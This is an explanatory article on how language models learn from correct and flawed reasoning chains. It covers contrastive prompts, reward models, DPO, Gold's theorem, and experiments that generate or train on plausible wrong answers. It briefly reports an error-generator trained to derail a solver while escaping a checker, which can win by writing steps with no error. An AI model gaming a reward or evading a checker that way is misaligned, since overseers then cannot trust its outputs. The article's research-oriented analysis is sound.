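# Learning from correct and flawed reasoning chains: prompts, human comparisons and training on pairs

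## Correct and flawed reasoning chains, and three ways to learn from them

A large language model can solve a problem by writing out its steps before it gives an answer. These steps are called a reasoning chain, or in some papers a "chain of thought" or "trace". The simplest way to get better chains from a model is to show it good ones. Other methods add flawed chains, which have at least one wrong step and usually a wrong answer, and mark them as flawed. People put these chains in the prompt, use them to train a second model that scores answers, or use them to train the model itself.

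### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. For the text "So long and thanks for", an example model in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. After "So long and thanks for all", the example model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

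A whole response works the same way. Write $x$ for the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The model assigns some probability to every possible response, and improving the model on a question means moving probability from the wrong responses to the right ones. In the formula, each token depends on all the earlier ones, including those the model itself produced, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

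The probabilities come from the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, they adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text.

### The ticket question

Here is a question with a small trap in it. A ticket costs 40. Its price rises by 25% and then falls by 25%. What does it cost now? A correct chain is:

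> 40 × 1.25 = 50. Then 50 × 0.75 = 37.5. The ticket costs 37.5.

The price ends up lower than it started because the 25% fall applies to a bigger number than the 25% rise did. The rise adds 10 (25% of 40), and the fall takes away 12.5 (25% of 50).

Without a chain, the model has to produce 37.5 straight after reading the question, whereas a chain puts the 50 in the text before the model does the second multiplication. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) say that one attraction of the approach is that problems with more steps get more computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to an earlier method named Scratchpad and to older systems that wrote out arithmetic in words. At first, users had to give a model worked examples to get it to write chains. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers now train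 models to write them by default.

Wei and colleagues left open how fully a chain accounts for the computation behind an answer. In any method built on chains, someone who marks a chain as correct is judging only the text, which does not establish what happened inside the network.

### Learning from demonstrations

A prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue. A demonstration is a solved example for the model to imitate, and it can go in either the prompt or the training data.

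A user who wants an answer to the ticket question can first write out another percentage problem with its chain and answer, then add the ticket question. This makes the model more likely to follow the same pattern, giving steps first and then an answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, uses "few-shot" for prompts with several demonstrations and "zero-shot" for prompts with only an instruction. GPT-3 typically had room for 10 to 100 demonstrations. In the version by Wei and colleagues, each demonstration consists of a question, a chain and an answer. They wrote eight demonstrations by hand and used the same eight for most of their arithmetic tests. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so what the model learns from the demonstrations is lost when the conversation ends, and the user has to include them again in the next one.

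Supervised fine-tuning puts the demonstrations into the weights. Developers collect questions with the responses they want, and for each one they compute the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which is minus the logarithm of the probability in the earlier formula. They then nudge the weights in the direction that makes the loss smaller, and so the response more probable. The sum runs over the tokens of the response only. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers mask out the question so that the model learns to write responses rather than to predict what users will ask. Good chains in the quantity that training needs are expensive to write, much more so than bare questions and answers, and this was one reason why Wei and colleagues preferred to put a few of them in a prompt.

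This loss does not distinguish correct responses from wrong ones. It makes whatever response is in the data more probable, whether that is the correct ticket chain, with its 37.5, or a wrong chain. For a model to learn from flawed chains, the information that they are flawed must therefore be supplied in the wording around the chain, in a score, or through a different loss.

### Flawed chains, pairs and labels

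There are many ways to get the ticket wrong. One is:

> The price goes up by 25% and then comes down by 25%. The two changes cancel, so the ticket costs 40.

This is a near miss, a flawed chain that is plausible and differs from a correct one in little. It reads the question properly, and it fails on a single false belief, that equal percentages up and down undo each other. A very different kind of failure looks like this:

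> 0.75 × 50 = 40. Then 37.5 × 50 = 1.25. The ticket costs 1.25.

These are the numbers from the correct chain in the wrong places, and the result makes no sense. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, produced flawed chains this way, using a program that finds the numbers, equations or names in a correct chain and shuffles them. They call the result incoherent and distinguish it from invalid reasoning, which stays on the subject and in order but contains a logical mistake.

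We might expect the near miss to teach more than the shuffled chain, because it isolates something a solver might really believe, whereas the shuffled chain teaches nothing in particular about percentages. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made this assumption when they designed *CAP-CoT*, a method that uses flawed chains to rewrite prompts. They argue that an obviously nonsensical chain is of little use, and that one too similar to the solver's own chain fails to expose a distinct error. This explains their design, but only an experiment can show whether shuffled chains teach less.

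A contrastive pair consists of a correct and a flawed chain for the same question, marked as such. Chia and colleagues write it as

$$E = (Q,\; T_{+},\; A_{+},\; T_{-},\; A_{-}).$$

In the ticket example, $Q$ is the question, $T_{+}$ the two multiplications, $A_{+}$ the answer 37.5, $T_{-}$ the claim that the changes cancel, and $A_{-}$ the answer 40. Because both chains address the same question, more of the difference between them is the mistake itself, although length and style can still differ. If the correct chain were about a ticket and the flawed one about a train, they would also differ in topic, vocabulary and probably length, and a model could learn from any of these differences instead.

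A chain can be marked with an outcome label or with step labels. An outcome label records whether the final answer is right. For the ticket, a program can compare the answer with 37.5 and return 1 or 0. Step labels rate each step separately. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people read a chain and mark each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that are subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. Only the labels up to and including the first mistake count. In the near miss, the first sentence is positive and the second is negative, so the labelling stops there.

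For a chain that is correct throughout, both kinds of label carry the same information. For a flawed chain with a wrong answer, the outcome label shows that there is a mistake, and the step labels show where it is. The two kinds of label can also conflict, as in "40 × 1.25 = 48. Then 48 × 0.75 = 37.5." Both multiplications are wrong, but the errors cancel and the final answer is right. The outcome label is therefore 1, while a careful reader marks the first step as negative. Lightman and colleagues point out that such chains pass automatic grading.

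Most people can nevertheless afford only outcome labels. These cost almost nothing wherever a program can check answers, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, while step labels are harder to collect. Lightman and colleagues released a dataset of 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, and they relied entirely on human labellers because they saw no simple way to automate the job. Lambert mentions a cheaper substitute, in which a model finishes the chain from a given step and the step is labelled according to whether the final answers are correct.

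### Three uses of the pair

Contrastive prompting shows the pair to the model at the moment it answers. The prompt contains the ticket question with its correct chain and its near miss, each under a heading that says which is which, followed by a new question. A variant asks the model to write both a correct and an incorrect solution itself. Whoever writes the prompt supplies the labels, and only the prompt changes, so the method also works on closed-weight models, which outsiders can use without having access to the weights. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) lists restricted access, too little computing power and too little labelled data as reasons why fine-tuning may be out of reach, and a prompt needs less of all three. Someone has to prepare only a handful of examples. For Chia and colleagues, this took no more work than ordinary demonstrations,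 since a program made the flawed halves. However, the prompt gets longer, and the user pays to process the extra text with every question. Elaborate versions also search for a better prompt. Chen and colleagues run the same model as solver, writer of flawed chains and critic, usually for two or three rounds, before they settle on a prompt.

Developers can also use the pair to train a reward model, which reads a question and a response and outputs a score. They usually start from a language model and adjust it until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher score. Traditionally, people decide which response is preferred. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who ranked alternative outputs for prompts from a set of about 33,000. Training the reward model doesn't change the policy, which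 is the model that writes the responses, seen as a probability distribution over them. Developers can then use the scores to pick the best of several responses or as the reward in further training. Human judgement is the main expense. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for comparison data costs about $500,000, with deliveries spread over perhaps six weeks. Many teams avoid this cost by having a language model compare the responses.

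A human comparison only rates one response above another. If a labeller compares the near miss, which ends in 40, with the shuffled chain, which ends in 1.25, she will sensibly choose 40, and a wrong answer enters the data as the preferred one. Jurafsky and Martin show a case adapted from a public dataset, where the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The preferred response falsely says that in the US all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies, and the rejected response is just "Yes." Lambert notes that all the responses in a comparison may be wrong, or all of them right, and a model can still learn from the ranking. Judging a response is easier than writing one, because a preference requires an opinion about the result and no knowledge of how to produce it, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) say in an earlier draft of their textbook. But in the ticket problem, a labeller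 who also thinks that the changes cancel will prefer 40 to 37.5. In mathematics, developers can avoid this by having a program build the pairs, with a correct answer as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected. Even then, the label covers the whole response and doesn't show which step went wrong, so *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats such comparisons as an extension of outcome labels.

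Finally, developers can use the contrast to change the policy's weights, so that the correct chain becomes more probable relative to the flawed one and the prompt needs no examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this from ready-made pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy answers the ticket question many times, a program compares each answer with 37.5, and the result is the reward. The labels can come from people, a reward model or a program, and a program is the least expensive source as long as the questions have answers it can check. Training also requires access to the weights and computing power. According to *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (2024), ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model takes at least 152 GB of graphics memory, or two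 large data-centre processors. Methods that train only a small number of parameters can manage with 16 GB on a single consumer card, at least for shorter texts. RLVR needs additional computing power to generate its attempts. Even so, Jurafsky and Martin note that supervised fine-tuning on instructions takes a small fraction of the computing power used in pretraining. The change stays in the weights from one conversation to the next, as do the effects of any wrong labels.

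## What flawed examples add to correct ones

A correct chain for the ticket question is evidence that multiplying by 1.25 and then by 0.75 is a good way to solve it, but it gives no evidence about the cancelling argument. A learner that sees only correct chains has to infer which reasoning they rule out, and researchers were asking when this is possible long before language models existed.

### Gold's theorem

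In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a proof about learning a language from examples. He treated a language as a set of strings. The learner knows which languages are possible, sees one string after another, and guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if, after some finite time, it settles on the right language and never changes its guess again. Gold compared two kinds of input. A "text" includes every string in the language at least once, in any order, and no other strings. An "informant" includes all strings, each labeled as in the language or not. According to Gold's abstract, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, an informant is enough for learning the context-sensitive languages, a rich class, but a text isn't enough even for the regular languages, a much simpler one.

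In *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, Johnson (2004) sets out the proof for any series of ever larger languages, and numbers can stand in for the sentences. Suppose the set to learn is either "1 to n", for some n, or "all whole numbers", and a teacher shows the learner only members of the set. The teacher shows 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses "just 1", as it eventually must, since that may be the right answer. The teacher then mixes in 2s until the guess is "1 to 2", then 3s, and so on. If the learner keeps changing its guess this way, it never settles on the right answer, "all whole numbers", even though the teacher is showing every whole number. If the learner instead jumps to "all whole numbers" after seeing only 1 to 7, the teacher never shows an 8, so the right answer is "1 to 7" and the learner stays wrong forever.

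The learner cannot recover from the jump because, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains, correct examples never contradict a guess that is too broad. A single example labelled as wrong can, as when "8 is not in the set" refutes "all whole numbers". If every string eventually arrives with a label, the learner can list the possible languages in some order and always guess the first one that fits the data so far. This works because only finitely many wrong languages come before the right one, and each is ruled out when a string on which it differs from the right one arrives with its label. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates the general result that labelled examples suffice for every countable class, meaning every class whose members can be put in a list.

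In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to false statements by language models. They treat the set of true statements as the "language", and a detector has to determine whether everything a model produces belongs to it. They prove that if the detector learns only from true statements, the task is exactly as hard as Gold's, and so impossible for most collections of candidate languages. The task becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector also gets false statements labelled as false.

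The labels matter here as much as the wrong examples do. Li and colleagues study a learner that sees pairs, with one member inside the set and one outside, and no mark to show which is which. Suppose the candidates are two sets, A and B, with nothing in common. A stream of pairs that each join a member of A to a member of B fits both candidates equally well, so the learner can never choose between them, whereas one correct example would have settled the matter. On clean data, a learner can identify strictly fewer classes from unmarked pairs than from correct examples alone. (With errors in the data, there are classes for which the pairs do better.)

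None of this proves that a language model needs wrong examples. Gold's learner has to succeed on every possible stream, including those of a malicious teacher, and it has unlimited time. Johnson thinks these conditions are too far from real childhood for the result to explain much about how children learn, and compares it with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which means that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, though the ones it misses don't come up in normal use. The same doubt applies to language models. Their probabilities also have to sum to one, so raising the probability of what is in the training data always lowers the probability of something else. The practical question is whether the near misses are among the responses that lose probability.

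### Winston's near misses

Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT thesis is about how a well-chosen wrong example can show a learner which feature counts. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), Minsky and Papert describe how his program learns what an arch is from scenes made of children's building blocks. The program turns each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as "supports" and "touches".

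The first scene is an arch, two upright blocks with a third lying across them, and the program stores the scene's network under that name. In the second scene the uprights touch. The program finds that this scene resembles the arch more than any other stored description, and tentatively classifies it as one. The teacher says it isn't an arch. The program has already listed the differences between the two scenes, so it adds a rule that the uprights must not touch. The third scene is also not an arch. Its support relations are missing, so the program adds a rule that the uprights must support the top. Finally the teacher shows an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, and the program widens its description to allow any prism as the top.

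The correct examples widened the program's description of an arch, and the wrong ones narrowed it. The first arch alone could not show that the gap between the uprights mattered much more than the shape of the top block. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15*, Winston stresses that the student learns something definite from a single example, where other methods might need 10,000 trials.

This works because a near miss differs very little from an arch. A heap of bricks differs in so many ways that the program could not identify which difference disqualifies it. The cancelling ticket chain is also a near miss. But Winston's program started with a list of relations and could edit just one. A language model has no such list, and each training example slightly changes a huge number of weights at once.

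### Three answers and their probabilities

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.40, a near miss also 0.40, and everything else together 0.20. Training multiplies each of these by some factor, and we then divide by the total so that they sum to one again:

$$p_i' = \frac{w_i\, p_i}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j}.$$

| What training does | Correct | Near miss | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
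| Nothing yet | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Doubles the correct answer | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Doubles the correct answer and the near miss | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Halves the near miss | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, after training on correct examples, the correct answer is now twice as probable as the near miss, although the training included no wrong answers.

The third row shows what happens if the near miss shares so much with the correct answer that training raises the probability of both equally. The two ticket chains have the same topic, the same numbers and much of the same wording, so an update that favours these features favours both chains. The correct answer gains a little probability, all of it from the "other" answers, and a program that picks the most probable answer still faces a tie. A developer who watches the training loss would see progress, because the loss depends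 only on the probability of the correct answer and falls from 0.92 to 0.81 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.40 and of 0.44).

In the last row, training directly lowers only the probability of the near miss. The correct answer is again twice as probable as the near miss, and the other answers rise from 0.20 to 0.25 because they receive some of the freed probability. If we first double both answers and then halve the near miss, we get 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, the same as in the second row. The wrong example therefore separates the correct answer from the near miss, which the correct examples failed to do.

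The sharing can also hurt the correct answer. If pushing the near miss down also halves the correct answer, all three end up at 0.33, and the model is worse than when it started. A real training run could land anywhere between these cases, so its effect has to be measured.

### The experiment with two heads

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, made such a measurement. They trained one model on correct examples and another on wrong ones, so that they could vary the number of each independently. They started from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used ARC, a set of multiple-choice grade-school science questions. One of the questions is which of sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water is a compound.

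From the base model they trained two "heads", each a small set of added weights on top of the same frozen model. The positive head trained on 6,615 questions with their correct answers ("table salt"). The negative head trained on questions with a wrong option picked at random ("salt water"). Both used the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so the negative head learned to make wrong answers more probable. The contrast enters only when the two heads score a candidate answer $a$ to a question $q$:

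$$\text{score}(a) = \log P_{+}(a \mid q) - \log P_{-}(a \mid q).$$

The system picks the option with the highest score. In the three-answer example, suppose the positive head gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11, and the negative head gives 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. The ratios are then about 2.2, 0.7 and 0.6, so the correct answer scores clearly highest. Anything that makes the answers equally probable in both heads cancels out in the subtraction.

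Hamdan and Yuret tested on 1,172 ARC questions kept out of training. They repeated the experiment with two other models and with HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the right continuation of a short text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Test | Base | Correct examples only | With negative head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
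| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

The learning curve is more surprising than the final results. Each doubling of the correct examples added less than one point on average, while going from 64 to 128 wrong examples added nearly 15 points, even though the extra 64 examples amount to only eight weight updates. Most of the improvement came between 64 and 256 wrong examples.

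They then changed parts of the method one at a time. Replacing the positive head with the untrained base model, so that the training data contained only wrong answers, gave a similar curve with the same jump. The model still saw correct answers during testing, because the test software put 25 correctly answered questions before every test question. They also varied how much the negative head counts in the score, and accuracy peaked when it counted about as much as the positive one.

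The more plausible the wrong answers were, the more they helped, in line with Winston. Wrong options from the same question worked best. Hamdan and Yuret also paired the science questions with random endings from HellaSwag, so that the "wrong answer" to the question about compounds was "is playing the piano". Even this brought accuracy to about 70%, which is better than training on correct answers alone.

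Finally, they tracked how each head's probabilities changed on the test questions. The positive head's probabilities rose for the correct answers but fell only slightly for the most probable wrong answer. This result lies between the second and third rows of the three-answer table. The negative head's probabilities rose a lot for the plausible wrong answers and less for the irrelevant ones, and they fell for the correct answers, although its training data contained no correct answers.

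### Knowledge already in the model, or a shortcut

Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the negative examples bring out knowledge the model already has. A few hundred wrong answers cannot contain the science needed for a thousand other questions, so the model must have learned it in pretraining. On this reading, the base model spreads its probability over all answers that sound plausible, and the negative head can be used to separate the true ones from the rest.

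Independent evidence suggests that Mistral-7B already had the knowledge. Its base score of 60% comes from a test format that shows the model the question with only one answer option at a time. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports the same score in this format, but 78.6 when the model, with no further training, sees all the options together and answers with a letter. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) reports a similar gap, 54.1 against 74.6.

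But this also makes the result look much less impressive. Showing the model the options, without any training, produces most of the gain from 60 to 81. The negative head scores under three points higher than that, though the comparison is rough because one set-up used 25 demonstrations and the other used 5. Much of the negative head's benefit may therefore come from compensating for a handicap that the test format created.

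Part of the repair may have nothing to do with wrong answers. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, observe that a correct option can lose because its wording is rare. If the right option is "Whirlpool bath", much of the probability for the right idea goes to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. They correct for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability without the question, which in logarithms means subtracting a second score, as Hamdan and Yuret do. On ARC-Challenge, this raised accuracy from 25.5% to 30.5% for the smallest GPT-3 model and from 43.2% to 45.5% for the largest, compared with ordinary scoring adjusted for length. A negative head trained on unrelated endings can't have learned much about wrong science, so its gain may come from this kind of correction. On HellaSwag, however, the same correction cut the largest model's accuracy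 from 77.2% to 53.5%, so it can't explain the gains there.

HellaSwag has a different weakness, which is that people wrote the right endings and a language model, GPT-2, generated the wrong ones. A negative head could score well by recognizing machine-written text, without knowing what happens next in the story. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested for such cues in *Artifacts or Abduction* by showing models only the four options, without the question. Llama-2 70B still picked the right HellaSwag ending 58.5% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. A dedicated head trained on 39,905 questions might do better still, so the 96.3% for Mistral-7B should carry little weight as evidence about knowledge.

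The ARC results are harder to dismiss, because the questions come from real school tests and none of the options are machine-written. Models in the study by Balepur and colleagues also beat guessing on ARC without the question, but they did worse when they saw each option alone, which is how the two heads see them. Hamdan and Yuret's own comparison is also evidence against a pure shortcut. One of their training sets paired each question with a wrong option from a different ARC question. These options have the same style as other wrong ARC options, so they should have worked equally well if the negative head were learning only how wrong options are written, but they worked less well than wrong options from the same question.

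Still, the two heads' score of 81% on ARC-Challenge is oddly high. Borchmann estimates, with GPT-4o as the judge, that 31% of the questions are hardly answerable without seeing the other options. For example, if a question asks which item has the greatest mass, whether "puppy" is correct depends on whether the other options include "horse" or only lighter animals such as "chicken". A system that guessed on all of these questions and got every other one right would score about 77%. The two heads may have done better because some options are likely to be correct whatever the others are ("elephant", for mass), or because the negative head did learn something about how test writers make up wrong options.

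A few experiments would help to separate the two readings, but Hamdan and Yuret report none of them. The simplest is to remove the question and score the options again with both heads. If the gain remains, it doesn't depend on the question. One could also train the negative head on ARC and test it on questions whose wrong options come from another source, or build a test in which every option is right for one question and wrong for another, so that an option's style doesn't indicate whether it is right. I would prefer a test that uses questions about invented facts, which no model can have seen in pretraining. The gain should disappear on these questions if it comes from hidden knowledge, but stay the same if it comes from a shortcut.

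Even on the favourable reading, the results cover only part of what a user of flawed chains needs. The models were small, the wrong examples were answers of a few words with no reasoning, and the system can only choose among options it is given. Hamdan and Yuret say that the two heads make it hard to generate text. The ratio may explain this, since a nonsense string to which the positive head assigns a very low probability can still win if the negative head assigns it an even lower one. They recommend the method for checking candidate answers. Getting a model to write better chains requires putting the contrast into its prompt or its weights, and either way the flawed chains have to be good enough to learn from.

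## Making flawed chains and checking that they are flawed

Hamdan and Yuret took their wrong answers from the wrong options that came with every question in their tests. Reasoning chains don't come with flawed versions, so someone has to produce them. The easiest methods tend to produce mistakes that no competent solver would believe, and methods that aim for believable mistakes sometimes produce chains with no mistake.

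### Keeping the model's own wrong attempts

The most direct method is to have the model answer each question several times, compare the answers with an answer key, and keep the attempts that got the wrong answer. This requires no second model and no human work beyond the key, and it collects the model's own mistakes.

Wrong attempts become rarer as the model improves. A model that gets the ticket question right in 80% of its attempts needs five attempts, on average, to produce a wrong one, and at 98% it needs fifty. A larger share of the rejected attempts are also correct ones rejected by mistake. If the checking program marks 1% of correct attempts as wrong, perhaps because it can't read "37.50", about 4% of the rejected attempts are really correct at 80% accuracy, and about a third are at 98%.

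Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Long Listening Thoughts*, ran into the shortage when they trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that can process sound, to reason about audio recordings. One round of sampling on 50,000 questions gave them 4,100 wrong attempts that passed their checks. A second round gave 4,300, but 1,800 of those were for questions already covered in the first round. When they had a larger language model write wrong chains for the same questions instead, they got 31,400.

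### Taking answers from a weaker model

Another way is to pair a stronger model's response with a weaker model's and label the stronger model's response as better without reading either one. *DCRM* (2025), which sorts preference datasets by where their pairs come from, describes this as an option whenever the two responses have different sources. This method requires two generations per question.

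Treating the larger model's response as the better one can work well. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the preferred responses came from a model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 1.5 billion, and training on these pairs improved models larger than either. Having GPT-4o choose the preferred response in each pair instead made little difference, except on one test of chat quality. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the pairs chosen by size did as well as one trained on a standard dataset that relied on much stronger models.

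As with human comparisons, the rejected response may still be right. Suppose the stronger model solves 70% of questions and the weaker one 50%, independently. The stronger model is right and the weaker one wrong in only 35% of pairs. In another 15% the reverse is true, and in the remaining 50% both are right or both are wrong. Checking the answers removes the bad pairs, but it also makes the size rule unnecessary, because the check alone determines the labels.

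### Shuffled numbers and inserted errors

The shuffling program that Chia and colleagues used takes almost no compute, and its chains helped in prompts. But most of the chains are nonsense, and a few are accidentally right. For example, if the program swaps only the first two numbers in the ticket chain, it gets "1.25 × 40 = 50", which is still true.

A language model can do the job with more care. *SeaPO* (2025) gives a model the question, a correct answer and one of three types of error, and has it rewrite the answer so that it contains that error. The aim is a moderate mistake, one that is neither absurd nor so slight that the answer stays nearly right. Naming the error gives control over the mix, and a list of error types is useful for this. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, sort wrong chains into nine kinds. Six of them look like this for the ticket:

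| Kind of error | What happens in the ticket chain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Reads "falls by 25%" as "falls by 25", so 50 − 25 = 25 | 25 |
| Knowledge | Relies on a false rule that equal percentages cancel | 40 |
| Logical | Finds the new price of 50 but applies the fall to the old one, so 40 × 0.75 = 30 | 30 |
| Calculation | Writes 50 × 0.75 = 35 | 35 |
| Formal | Reasons correctly but puts the answer where the program doesn't look | 37.5 |
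| Evaluation | Reasons correctly, but the answer key is wrong | 37.5 |

The other three are programming errors, missed boundary cases, and a mixed group that includes hallucination and redundancy. The chains in the last two rows both reach 37.5 by valid steps, but a program that collects rejects automatically would label both as flawed.

*Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) uses no answer key. The model attempts a question, then reads its attempt and writes an instruction meant to make its reasoning on that question go wrong. The method can therefore be used on questions that no program can check, but it doesn't confirm that the instruction worked.

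That confirmation is useful because models often fail to produce flawed reasoning when asked. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to take one correct step from a solution, choose one of five error types and rewrite the step with that error. They then had a solver finish the problem several times from each version of the step. They kept a pair only if the solver succeeded at least 75% of the time after the original step and never after the altered one. Only 21.5% of the altered steps passed this test. The rest may have been harmless rewordings, or real errors from which the solver recovered.

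Two rounds of training raised the figure to 33.6%. The generator gets a reward of 1 if its step derails the solver and also goes undetected by a second model that checks for errors, and −1 otherwise. When the researchers left out the examples that had failed to derail the solver, the rate fell to 12.1%. A generator that learns only to avoid detection can do so by writing steps that contain no error.

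### Training a model to be convincingly wrong

Di and colleagues apply the same idea to whole chains, and call the results Plausible Negative Samples. They take Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, and train it by reinforcement learning to give wrong answers with good-looking reasoning. For each maths problem the model writes eight responses, and training favours the ones that score above the group's average. The score of a response $y$ is

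$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,r_{\text{rm}}(y) + 0.5\,r_{\text{cot}}(y) & \text{right format, wrong answer} \\ 0.5\,r_{\text{cot}}(y) & \text{right format, correct answer} \\ -1 & \text{wrong format.} \end{cases}$$

The format test has five mechanical rules, such as requiring a non-empty answer in a marked box after the reasoning, and a language model must also confirm that the response contains real mathematical steps. The term $r_{\text{rm}}$ comes from a reward model that Di and colleagues trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They limit its raw score to between −3.5 and 3.5, round it to one of eleven values so that the generator isn't rewarded for tiny differences, and rescale it to between 0 and 1. For $r_{\text{cot}}$, a language model gives 0 to 3 points each for relevance, whether the steps support the conclusion, following instructions and clean writing, and the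 total is divided by 12.

The scores in this ticket example are invented for illustration. A near miss that ends in 40, with a raw reward-model score of 3 and 11 of the 12 points, gets 1 + 0.46 + 0.46 = 1.92. A correct chain with the same 11 points gets 0.46. An incoherent chain with the lowest reward-model score and 3 points gets 1.13, provided it passes the format test. Every wrong answer in the right format therefore scores higher than every correct one, and the quality terms determine how the wrong answers rank.

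To test the chains, they trained three models by ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems. Then they gave each model a round of DPO, with its own correct solutions as the preferred responses and the generator's chains as the rejected ones. For one baseline, the rejected responses were instead ordinary samples chosen only because their final answer was wrong. For another, the rejected responses came from a generator trained with a language model's quality ratings. For a third, they skipped DPO and fine-tuned the model to imitate wrong chains. The table gives the reported averages over five maths tests and two science tests.

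| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.28 | 29.01 | 19.70 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| RL, then imitation of wrong chains | 37.86 | 31.89 | 23.42 |
| RL, then DPO with ordinary wrong samples | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| RL, then DPO with judge-trained generator | 38.69 | 31.98 | 22.46 |
| RL, then DPO with plausible wrong samples | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

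Plausible samples are the only addition that beats reinforcement learning alone on all three models, and the margins are small (0.46, 0.55 and 0.24 points). The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained by reinforcement learning, which matches none of these margins. That figure equals the gap on Qwen2.5-7B between plausible samples and the imitation of wrong chains (39.89 − 37.86). The averages are also too low, because they divide the sum of seven test scores by eight. Dividing by seven gives gains of 0.28 to 0.63 points.

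Gains of this size could easily be noise, and the table doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score on the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, rose from 11.00 to 14.67, or about one more problem solved. The ARC score rose by almost five points, while the scores on Olympiad problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell. On Llama, plausible samples rank above ordinary ones only because of GPQA, where the model trained with ordinary samples scored 21.21%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that something went wrong. Without GPQA, ordinary samples score higher overall, at 28.5 against 27.8.

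The ablation is more informative. Di and colleagues skipped the initial reinforcement learning, applied DPO directly to the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, and removed one part of the generator's reward at a time. With the full reward, the average on the five maths tests rose from 33.28 to 34.53. Without the requirement that the answer be wrong, it fell from 33.28 to 26.99. The likelier explanation for this drop is that training made the model less likely to produce correct reasoning. Di and colleagues attribute it to pairs in which both chains are correct, which give the model nothing to discriminate, but that would have left the score roughly unchanged.

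Dropping the format test gave 31.54, and dropping the reward-model score gave 32.32. Both results are also below the untrained model's, so DPO on slightly worse flawed chains was worse than no DPO.

Di and colleagues also offer direct evidence that their chains are plausible. Their reward model scores them much like correct solutions, and far above ordinary wrong samples. But the generator was trained on that reward model's scores, so we should expect this result, and it is weak evidence that anyone else would find the chains plausible. The error types are better evidence because a different language model identified them. It found mostly logical errors in ordinary wrong samples and mostly knowledge errors, such as a misremembered theorem, in the plausible ones.

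Training the generator takes far more resources than sampling. It needs its own reward model, two kinds of judgement from a language model during training, and a server with 32 data-centre processors for the reinforcement learning. Once trained, the generator can be used for several models, as it was here. Still, improving the flawed chains may not be the best use of these resources. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes from theory and from experiments on several tasks that the quality of the preferred responses matters most, and that of the rejected ones comparatively little.

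### One author or two

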